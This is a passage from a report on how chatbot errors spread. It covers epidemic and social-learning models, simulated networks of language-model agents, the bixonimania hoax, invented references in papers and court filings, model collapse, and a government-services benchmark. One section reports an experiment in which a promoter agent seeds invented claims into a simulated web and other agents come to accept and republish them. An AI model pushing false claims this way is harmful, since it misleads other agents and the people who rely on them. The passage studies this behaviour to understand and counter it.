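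To allow for the shrinking number of people left to convince, epidemiologists use the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. For a false claim, the infected are those sharing it and the recovered are those who have stopped. If r is the number of people each early believer convinces and s is the share of the town that didn't believe the claim at the start, the share z that ever believes it satisfies

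z = 1 − s × e^(−rz)

With r at 1.2 and 1,500 first believers, about 320,000 people end up believing the claim. If the company had fixed the chatbot sooner, when the claim had only 300 believers, the total would still be about 315,000. With r at 0.4, the same early fix would have cut the total from 2,500 to 500. In this model, a fast fix is therefore very effective below the threshold but nearly useless above it.

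*Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) objects that the SIR model predicts near-universal exposure above the threshold, whereas real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. This overstates the model's prediction, since the formula gives 32% of the town at a reproduction number of 1.2 and reaches 94% only at about 3. But the objection has a sound basis, because the SIR model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a real town, a claim can spread through one school group until everyone in it has heard it, without ever reaching the next school.

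An average also doesn't show how unevenly people share. An average of 0.4 could come from many believers each telling a friend or two, or from one influencer convincing 600 people while the other 1,499 believers tell nobody. In the second case, the claim's spread depends almost entirely on whether the influencer happens to ask the chatbot.

### Amplification and checking

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, replace the count of believers with an average level of distortion, meaning how far people's beliefs are from the truth. In each round, people take some of their information from one another and some from AI. Three things determine how much of the old distortion survives into the next round:

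carry-over = amplification × share of errors that survive checking × share of information from other people

Amplification is above one if resharing and ranking algorithms make errors count for more as they circulate. If the AI keeps making errors of the same size, distortion settles at a fixed level as long as the carry-over is below one. The formula has the same shape as the one for the town:

long-run distortion = (AI's error × share surviving checking × share of information from AI) / (1 − carry-over)

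Suppose 80% of errors survive checking and people get a quarter of their information from AI. With no amplification, the carry-over is 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and people end up half as far from the truth as the AI is. With amplification of 1.5, the carry-over is 0.9 and they end up twice as far from the truth as the AI. At 1.7, the carry-over exceeds one and distortion in the model grows without limit, which couldn't happen in reality. Bos and Bosi use an approximation that holds only near the truth, so it can indicate when small errors start to grow but not how far they go.

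They then let the AI retrain on what people believe, and work out how much of its error a regulator would have to filter out to keep distortion from growing. In the example with amplification of 1.5, the regulator would have to filter out half. They conclude that if people would keep errors in check without AI, heavier use of AI calls for stronger filtering. But by their own formula, no filtering is needed in that case. Filtering becomes necessary only if errors would grow through human sharing alone, and then heavier use of AI reduces the filtering needed. In the example, no filter is necessary once people get half their information from AI.

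In the version with retraining, this odd result follows from the assumption that the AI only absorbs errors from its earlier output and from people, and never invents new ones. Real chatbots do invent errors, so the result is not evidence that using them more would protect anybody.

### People and a chatbot that learn from each other

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whose information shapes what people come to believe. It starts from the DeGroot model, a standard description of social learning in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. It then adds an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them.

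Everyone is trying to estimate one number, such as how many jobs a new warehouse will bring. Each person starts with a private guess that is right on average, and nobody gets any further evidence. The symbols are:

- pᵢ(t) is person i's belief in round t.
- Tᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on person j's belief. Each person's weights add up to one.
- a(t) is the chatbot's output in round t.
- αⱼ is the weight of person j's belief in the chatbot's training data. These weights also add up to one.
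- βᵢ is person i's reliance on the chatbot, between 0 and 1.
- ρ is the share of its old output that the chatbot keeps in each round, so a low ρ means fast updating. (It has nothing to do with the correlation of errors, which often has the same symbol.)

From the first round on, beliefs and output change like this:

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

a(t + 1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σⱼ αⱼ pⱼ(t)

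People's beliefs eventually converge on one number. Since all the guesses are equally informative, the best possible estimate is their simple average. The "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the number people settle on.

In this example, three neighbours give equal weight to themselves and one another. Person 1 guesses 90 jobs and the other two guess 60 each. Without a chatbot, they settle on the simple average, 70, and person 1's guess has a weight of one-third. In the second case, a chatbot learns only from person 1, with β = 0.2 for everyone and ρ = 0.5. The neighbours first average their guesses once, while the chatbot's first output is person 1's guess. The neighbours and the chatbot then influence each other.

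| Round | Weight of person 1's guess in everyone's belief | Weight of person 1's guess in the chatbot's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Long run | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For this case, the long-run weight simplifies to

(β × 1 + (1 − ρ) × ⅓) / (β + 1 − ρ) = (0.2 + 0.167) / 0.7 ≈ 0.52

The neighbours now settle on an estimate of about 76 jobs instead of 70, although none of them lied and each gets only a fifth of each new belief from the chatbot. Person 1 has more influence on the final estimate than the other two combined, only because the chatbot learned that person's views.

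The example shows how a chatbot can reweight people's information, but not the paper's main result, which concerns the speed of updating. In the example, slower updating makes the reweighting worse. With ρ at 0.9, person 1's weight rises to 0.78, because the chatbot's first output, which came from person 1 alone, persists longer.

### Updating speed, and one system or several

For the result on speed, Acemoglu and colleagues divide people into a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among themselves. This already distorts what people learn. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, its guesses should get two-thirds of the weight. In the model, they get exactly that when everyone mixes freely, but their weight approaches 80% as the groups separate, because people in the minority hear from the majority more than people in the majority hear from the minority.

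A developer could correct this by giving the minority more weight in the chatbot's training data, but won't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that bring people closer to the best estimate across a whole range of circumstances. They prove that a range of such weights exists if the chatbot's updating speed, ρ, is below a threshold, and that essentially none exist above it. A chatbot that updates quickly closely follows people's current beliefs, which already reflect the majority's influence and the chatbot's own earlier output, and feeds them back to people.

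The theorem doesn't prove that fast updating always harms people, or that slow updating always helps them. Its standard is strict, because the same weights have to work for every level of reliance, from almost none to almost total. A developer who could measure how people use its chatbot would face an easier problem. The proof also covers only very divided societies. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, ties within a group have to be more than four times as likely as ties between groups, and more than 40 times as likely at the top of the range. The threshold doesn't correspond to any known timetable, so a company can't use it to decide whether to retrain every month or every year.

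If the majority is twice as large as the minority and supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the chatbot makes learning worse than having no chatbot, and the harm grows as the groups separate. Favouring the minority in training does not reliably fix this. When people rely on the chatbot only a little, doing so helps if the groups are moderately separated, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and also does harm if they barely talk to each other.

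Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues compare one global system with several local ones. Suppose nurses know about the hospital and dockers know about the port. Each subject has its own local system, which learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge, and that group relies on the system more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local systems leave people better informed on both subjects than they would be with no system. Replacing the local systems with one global system makes people worse informed on at least one subject, because giving nurses more weight improves what people learn about the hospital but worsens what they learn about the port.

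The result depends largely on the model's assumptions. People who know nothing about a subject start with a belief of zero instead of no belief, so almost any change that gives the informed group more weight improves the outcome. The global system also has to use the same weights for every subject. A commercial chatbot with web search doesn't have to, since it can look up the hospital's website for one question and the port authority's for another. The comparison is therefore a better argument against treating all sources alike than against having one large chatbot.

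### Simulated students

Researchers can also simulate thousands of individual people instead of solving equations. An early example is *Quantifying the uncertainty of LLM hallucination spreading in complex adaptive social networks* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which simulated 2,000 university students in six subject groups. The researchers had versions of GPT-3.5 produce false statements, then asked GPT-3.5 to identify them as false. They treated a version's falsehoods as more plausible if they were harder to spot.

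Each simulated student had a level of discernment and a willingness to share. Students who recognized a statement as false didn't pass it on, but the others might. With a plausibility score of 0.375, the falsehood didn't spread at all. At 0.425 it spread slowly, and at higher scores it reached almost everyone, though the students it reached didn't necessarily believe it.

A difference of 0.05 on an invented scale thus separated no spread from some spread, so the source of the numbers matters. Hao and colleagues based discernment on American education statistics, and willingness to share on how 1,899 people were connected in a Facebook network. Neither measures how people respond to a chatbot's answer, and a student may reject a falsehood that GPT-3.5 accepts. The researchers compared their results with an earlier simulation of rumours and found curves of a similar shape, but they had no record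 of a real chatbot error to check them against. Their simulation also starts with one person passing on the falsehood, so it leaves out the many others who could get the same answer directly from the chatbot.

### Networks of language models

More recent simulations replace the programmed rules with language models that read messages and reply. They are appealing because, as *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) points out, experiments within human social networks are hard to run.

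In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) connected 100 copies of a small Llama model and gave 35 of them a passage containing the answer to a question. The other 65 got a random mix of passages, including incomplete, wrong and empty ones. For ten rounds, the models read one another's answers and chose between a correct answer, a wrong one and "don't know".

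Errors spread to models that had been right, but correct answers spread too. When models could exchange only their answers to questions about recent news, on average 59% ended up right and 41% wrong, though results varied very widely. When they could add about 100 tokens (word fragments) of explanation, 66% ended up right and 23% wrong. Giving the correct passages to the best-connected models raised the share that ended up right, but giving them to poorly connected ones made little difference.

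Adding more models didn't reliably help, and larger networks did worse on facts that had changed since the models' training ended. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong prior beliefs. Each extra copy had presumably learned the same outdated fact, so more models contradicted a correct answer.

### The "Mandela effect" simulation

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tried to create something similar among AI agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions as well as answer questions. They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan. In the main experiment, they told one agent to promote a claim and gave five "honest" agents no such instruction. The agents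 exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web. The promoter published articles there, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

When asked directly, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds together, the honest agents' acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, had the highest rate. Averaged over three network layouts, acceptance was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Qwen models even accepted an average of 82% of the claims that couldn't possibly be true, such as the discovery of a largest prime number.

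In one trial with GPT-5.5, an agent came to accept a promoter's claim that it had first been unsure about. In the first round, its search for the Rowan wristband returned the promoter's article and two genuine pages about other Xiaomi products. The agent answered that it was uncertain, because nothing independent supported the claim. In the second round, another agent told it that the claim was true, and its search returned three articles that looked like separate sources but all traced back to the promoter, who had written one of them. The other two were by agents that had believed the promoter. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

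Web search spread the claims more than conversation between agents did. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, switching off one channel at a time. Agents that could only talk to one another accepted 27.5% of the claims, while agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0%, slightly more than the 84.4% with every channel open. In the terms of the town count, most of the spread was broadcast from a shared source, with little contagion. The simulated web was also a complete data void, because the researchers had made sure that none of the background pages mentioned the invented items, so a search could find nothing to contradict the promoter. A question about a tax deadline would be a very different test because it has an official page that a search could find.

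This also helps explain why the false beliefs persisted without their source. When the researchers removed the promoter after several rounds, acceptance among two of the smaller models changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds. The promoter's articles, and those of the agents it had convinced, were still available.

Yu and colleagues then tested four remedies on Qwen3-8B. They applied two from the start and the other two only after the claim had spread and the promoter had left.

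| Remedy | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| "Official source" labels on the background pages | 83.4% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% |

The labels were unlikely to work, since the official pages didn't address the claim. The refuting article did surprisingly well, even though as many as 30 articles supported the claim. The notice worked best, but it reached every agent and named the exact claim. Nobody can do that for people who heard a false answer in a private conversation with a chatbot. The refuting article is closer to their situation, since they or their chatbot might find one later.

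Acceptance rates also depend on which model promotes the claims. In a smaller test with 100 of the claims, Qwen3-8B was always the promoter, and Claude Opus 5's acceptance rate was 10%. In the same network layout, the rate was 47% when the promoter was another copy of Claude Opus 5. The two tests used different sets of claims, which may explain part of the gap, but a stronger model probably also writes more convincing falsehoods.

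### Do these results apply to people?

The simulations by Jain and colleagues and Yu and colleagues study language models themselves, so they are useful evidence about agents that share information but much weaker evidence about residents of a town. A simulated agent has to consider the same claim ten times and state a position each time, whereas most people would hear it once and take little notice. People can also check a claim about a clinic by phoning it, or find it closed when they get there.

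Language models also seem to agree with one another too readily. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* cites research in which models trained to follow human preferences tended to seek consensus even without being asked to play a character. A simulated town may therefore converge on one belief, true or false, when people in a real town would keep disagreeing. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) tests which parts of the classical theories, such as stubbornness or a preference for like-minded company, best explain how groups of models change their opinions. That could help researchers settle the open question of when a group of models is a fair substitute for a group of people.

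In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) compared language models' survey answers with those of real people. They used two American surveys and one South Korean survey, in which a total of 1,571 people had rated false claims about health, climate change or pandemic politics. For each respondent, they gave the models a profile of the person's background, attitudes and social contacts, and asked the models to answer as that person would.

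| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between believing and being willing to share | 0.34 to 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Variation in answers that the profiles explain | 4% to 23% | 58% to 87% |

The simulated respondents were willing to share roughly what they believed. Real people often keep quiet about things they believe, and sometimes share things they don't. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. A simulation in which belief leads almost automatically to sharing could overestimate how far a believable error spreads and underestimate how far an amusing one does. The town count could also underestimate the spread of amusing errors, since it lets only believers pass the claim on.

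The simulated answers also depended almost entirely on attitudes such as trust in science, and hardly at all on whom the person talks to. Both mattered in the real surveys. This is a weakness in a tool for studying how claims pass between people.

Mathematical models avoid these problems, but they need numbers that nobody has. Acemoglu and colleagues leave experiments to future research. Applying their equations to a town would require knowing how much weight residents give a chatbot compared with their neighbours, but surveys record only how often people use chatbots. It would also require knowing whose writing the chatbot learned from, which the big AI companies don't disclose.

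The town count needs less data, and existing research gives rough values for some of its inputs. The 6% error rate is close to the 5.9% of voting answers that could have misled a voter before the 2026 midterms, although that figure combines many different errors rather than measuring one recurring error. Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that between a third and a half of users would accept a wrong answer, depending on the chatbot's manner. How many people each believer convinces is still unknown. If the number is 0.1, the chatbot's error misleads fewer than 1,700 people in a town of a million, but if it is 1.2, the error could mislead nearly a third of the town.

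## Do false answers return to the models as sources?

If someone publishes a chatbot's false answer on a web page, other chatbots may later use that page as a source. A chatbot can find the page through a search and repeat the claim, sometimes within hours, as Grok did with the AI-written note about the Boston protest. A developer can also collect the page as training text and, months later, release a model that has learned the claim.

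Correcting the page can stop chatbots from retrieving the error once search engines pick up the change, but it can't fix a model that has already trained on the old version. However, a single page usually has much less effect through training than through search. Models are unreliable on true facts that appeared only once in their training text, and a false statement that appeared once should be equally hard to learn. A search can give the model that same page directly, and in a data void it may be the only page on the topic.

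Whether the fast loop keeps going depends on how many new false pages each false page leads to. Nobody has measured this, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose chatbots use a false page in 1,000 answers, and one user in 5,000 republishes the answer where a search can find it. Each false page then leads to 0.2 new ones on average, and the total, including the original, levels off at 1.25 pages. If one user in 500 republished the answer, each false page would lead to two new ones on average, and they would keep multiplying until somebody stepped in.

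### A disease that doesn't exist

The best-documented case began with a hoax by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, who wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens makes the eyes sore and discolours the eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been through peer review. The first post appeared in mid-March and the papers on 26 April and 6 May.

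Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were a joke. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the methods section describes the whole paper as made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab.

Chatbots soon described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania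 only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data works, and chose the kinds of site that the Common Crawl archive collects. But the first answers came within weeks of the first blog post, too soon for a model trained on it to have been released. The April answers therefore probably came from web searches or, where the question named the disease, from models' tendency to accept a false premise. They are evidence for the fast loop, through search, but provide little evidence about the slow loop, through training.

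A genuine medical paper then cited the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with severe darkening spent more time looking at screens, and the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. It is unclear whether a chatbot suggested the reference or the researchers found it themselves.

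The journal *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the reason was three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and the researchers disagreed with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal had made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, but she gave no figures comparing chatbots' answers before and after the citation.

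The preprint server has taken down both fake papers. After the journal *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to answer correctly. Coverage of the hoax had filled the data void, so people searching for the disease could now learn that it was fake. Most invented facts never get such coverage.

### References to papers that nobody wrote

In the bixonimania case, people wrote the original falsehood. Invented references are closer to a complete loop, because a chatbot makes up a paper, a researcher cites it, a database lists it, and the next researcher or chatbot finds it there.

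Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Formatting errors and obscure sources had always made some references impossible to match to a real title, but the share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022. The researchers counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. For example, if the unmatched share rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, they would estimate that 0.4% of references were hallucinated.

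By August 2025, the estimated rate of invented references was 0.27% for journal articles in PubMed Central, a medical archive, and 1.91% for SSRN, a server for social science and law preprints. The four collections studied gained an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method attributes the whole increase to AI, though fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

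Smaller studies that checked suspicious references by hand also found a rise:

- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found invalid references in 604 of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. The share of papers affected rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from a single conference, the most recent.
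- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Journals and conferences miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 76.7% of those who review papers said they don't check references thoroughly. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that cited non-existent papers attributed to real academics, two of whom confirmed that they hadn't written them.

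It is less clear whether fabricated references are spread across many papers or concentrated in a few. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which a small share of the references had no match, but *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys of AI research, all in four papers. A sample of 50 is too small to settle the question, but the answer affects how many references journals need to check. If a few careless papers contain most of the fabricated references, a journal could check a handful in each paper and reject the worst papers, but it would have to check every reference if many papers contain one each.

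Some invented references recur, such as "Education Governance and Datafication", an article supposedly written by Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh and Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson came across several papers citing it, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) describes how the invented article took on a "life of its own". Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this reference. The study concludes that models build such citations in predictable ways from real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

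That finding complicates the case for a loop. If models tend to combine the same names and keywords, many researchers could get the same non-existent reference from separate conversations without anyone copying it. That would be a correlated error, like the package names that five companies' models all invented. But people also copy false references. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, points out that non-existent papers circulated before language models, and describes one with 43 citations on Google Scholar, Google's search engine for research. Citation counts don't show whether a reference was copied or generated repeatedly, so researchers would have to trace where each author found it.

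Google Scholar makes copying more likely because it lists works that appear only in other papers' references, so a careful author who looks up a phantom may find an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own method accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it probably misses the phantoms that have spread furthest.

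Zhao and colleagues also warn that future models will learn these references, because developers train on the same open-access papers. The prediction is reasonable, but they didn't test whether any model had learned one.

### Court filings and an AI-written encyclopedia

Invented references have also reached the courts. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants who filed them had most often used chatbots. Courts are better placed than journals to catch these errors because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up each case. A false answer would return as a source if a judge relied on an invented case and later lawyers cited the judgment.

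Chatbots can use an AI-written encyclopedia as a source. By January 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini were citing Grokipedia, which xAI's software writes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes this case in its public record of AI incidents, under the title *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*. The entry is itself AI-generated, and it is inconsistent. Its summary states that the citations have already spread misinformation, but it classifies the case as a hazard instead of an incident because nobody had reported concrete harm.

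Many Grokipedia articles may be accurate, so citing one isn't necessarily an error. But these citations can spread one company's mistakes to its competitors' products. Someone who doubted an answer from Grok and asked ChatGPT might get the same claim back with a link to Grokipedia, and mistake it for independent confirmation.

### What repeated rewriting removes

Text can also degrade as it passes between AI systems, even if no one invents anything. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested this with a version of the telephone game. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and told it to pass on the important parts to another AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message, with the same instruction. This continued for 100 steps, and the researchers ran the chain 100 times.

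The original story contained 26 tracked details, such as names, dates, the 6–3 council vote and a councilman's warning that costs were likely to rise. On average, 8.8 survived. Names and places were the most likely to survive, while the chain removed quotations, expressions of doubt and the sources of claims. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

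In a separate test, people read either an original text or the version that came out of the chain. Those who read the rewritten version recalled the facts less well, yet rated it as more credible and polished. The rewriting had removed figures and other details, so the lower recall is unsurprising. The higher credibility ratings are more worrying, because readers would need those details to check the story.

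Few news stories go through 100 rewrites, but most of the loss happened in the first 20. Some of the loss also came from the instruction to give the important parts. Telling the model to keep every fact would presumably preserve more of them. Losing a detail is also different from adding a false one, since a reader of the final version might not learn that costs were likely to rise but wouldn't necessarily believe anything untrue.

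### Model collapse

A similar problem, called model collapse, occurs if developers train each generation of models largely on text from the one before. Over successive generations, the models lose knowledge, starting with rare facts.

Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain village festival, and a model writes 10,000 sentences that reflect its training text perfectly. The chance that none of them mentions the festival is

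(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model trains only on those sentences, there is a 37% chance that its training data won't mention the festival. If that happens, no later model in the chain can recover it. A subject that appears in one sentence in 100 is almost certain to survive. Chance alone therefore removes rare facts over time, even if no model writes anything false.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how many rare words survive when each generation of a very simple language model learns from the last one's output, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations trained only on such output, the training text kept 20% of its original rare words. It kept 49% when 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, and 75% when 30% did. Adding new output to all the earlier text preserved every rare word.

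Le also considers a world in which facts change, so that a perfect copy of an old answer can be wrong. Three numbers determine how much a chain of models gets right:

- φ (phi) is the share of facts that fresh human text supplies to each generation.
- σ (sigma) is the share of the remaining facts that survive copying from the previous model.
- u is the share of facts that change between generations.

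In the long run,

share of facts the model has right = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u))

Some of the other facts are missing, and for the rest the model gives an answer that used to be true. If 95% of facts survive copying and 10% change in each generation, Le's equations give these results:

| Facts that fresh text supplies | Right | Outdated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
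| 30% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 87% | 8% | 5% |

Outdated answers matter more for misinformation than missing ones, because a model's answer may give an old tax threshold with no sign of doubt. Le tested the equations on a small language model and 2,000 fictional facts. As predicted, outdated answers became more common as the facts changed faster. Models that started from their predecessor's internal numbers, instead of from scratch, retained more facts when nothing changed but gave more outdated answers when facts changed.

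These results show that collapse can happen and under which conditions, but not that it is happening to commercial chatbots, which are far larger than the models Le trained. Developers also keep their old human-written text, and keeping it prevented collapse in the experiment. Many chatbots can also look up facts that have changed. Collapse doesn't explain well how any one false claim spreads, because it mostly makes models forget.

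### If people stop finding things out

The supply of fresh text depends on people, who may write less of it if they can ask a chatbot. Le models this using Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose a correct answer is worth £10 to a resident, and finding it herself takes £2 worth of effort, leaving her £8 better off. Asking a free chatbot is worth more than that if it is right more than 80% of the time. People therefore keep switching to the chatbot, and the supply of fresh information shrinks, until the chatbot is right only 80% of the time. At that point they are no better off than if the chatbot didn't exist. In Le's model, people who check the chatbot's answers can sometimes avoid this outcome.

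Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar reach a gloomier conclusion in a 2026 model of what they call knowledge collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains and criticises their model. The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. An AI system that supplies the diagnosis helps the patient but, in the model, adds nothing to general knowledge.

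In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, general knowledge fades at a rate δ each period, and effort e replenishes it at a rate λ. It settles at

general knowledge = λ × e / δ

If people halve their effort, general knowledge eventually halves too. That loss can cause further losses, because people need general knowledge to use what they learn about a case, so effort becomes even less worthwhile as general knowledge declines. Past a certain point, a more accurate AI system can leave society worse off. These effects depend on how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves. If they cut it by only a tenth, general knowledge falls by about a tenth, and the model need not collapse.

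Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model's creators didn't estimate this response. They also object to the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge and to the assumption that AI can't produce the general kind. Their objection to that assumption is strong, because an AI system that solves a new problem adds to general knowledge if someone publishes the solution. They think the proposed remedy, deliberately keeping AI less accurate, is politically unworkable.

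The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. According to research that Kallel and El Louadi cite, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This drop in public questions doesn't show that people know less, because the same discussions may have moved to private chats and company documents, and programmers may have spent the time they saved on harder problems.

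Even if knowledge only moved out of public view, the shift could still create data voids. For example, if residents all asked a chatbot about a new parking rule instead of discussing it on a local forum, nobody would post the correction that a later search might have found.

### Filters, traceable sources and corrections

Filtering can keep false text out of the models' sources, though existing filters miss most of it. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server, reject papers for poor quality, and the rejected papers contain invented references at 4.5 times the rate of the accepted ones. But moderators reject only a small share of submissions, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still get through.

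The wrong filter can make matters worse. In one of Le's tests, a filter kept only the half of the model's output that most resembled human writing. After 12 generations, the training text retained about 2% of its rare words, compared with 20% when Le discarded half at random. Such a filter favours plausible text, including well-written falsehoods. A filter that checks claims against an outside source can work better because it adds information the model didn't have.

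Linking a chatbot to sources can stop it from inventing references. Tay explains that some academic search tools retrieve papers from a fixed database and copy the details from its records, so the model can't make up a title. The model can still misstate what a real paper found, and a general chatbot that searches the open web has no such database. Digital Humanities Now reports that web search in newer models reduces invented references, while Zhao and colleagues found the total number of invented references still rising in 2025. These findings can both be true, because the total also depends on how many people use chatbots to find references. If that number tripled while the error rate halved, the total would rise by half.

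Some errors do disappear. Chatbots stopped confirming bixonimania after the press exposed it, and several stopped treating the fake Ryanair photograph as real after Full Fact's article. In both cases, someone noticed the falsehood and published a page that later searches could find. An invented reference is harder to remove because the paper it names has no publisher to withdraw it, and each journal that printed the reference has to issue its own correction.

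## How can public agencies supply and correct information?

In spring 2026, a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK could return an AI Overview that gave the fee as £40 by post or £13 online. Many charities are companies, and the fee for registering a company had risen on 1 February to £124 by post or £100 online. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) explains that the old figures came from the government's own website, GOV.UK. The site's main page on registering a company was correct, but Google's software had used a neglected page that mentioned charities.

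The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) has begun to remove such pages and needed no new legal powers to do so. An agency can also test what chatbots get wrong about its subject, run its own chatbot and publish corrections.

### Testing chatbots on official questions

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) introduced a large public set of test questions about government services. Several of them work at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit. They had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit. Eleven models then answered without web search. The four ChatGPT models answered 500 questions each, and the other seven answered 7,355 each.

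A program split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the official answer. Precision is the share of claims that the official answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the official answer, up to a maximum of 1. The two combine into an F1 score, as in the PolitiFact experiment. Suppose the official answer contains 10 facts and supports 8 of a chatbot's 20 claims. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8, and the score is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.53. The other 12 claims lower the score even if they are true.

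| Model | Average score | Median score | Extra claims per answer | Declined to answer | Most that can have scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% | 12% |

The last column follows from the published averages. If a model's scores have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the share of answers scoring zero can't exceed

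s² / (s² + m²)

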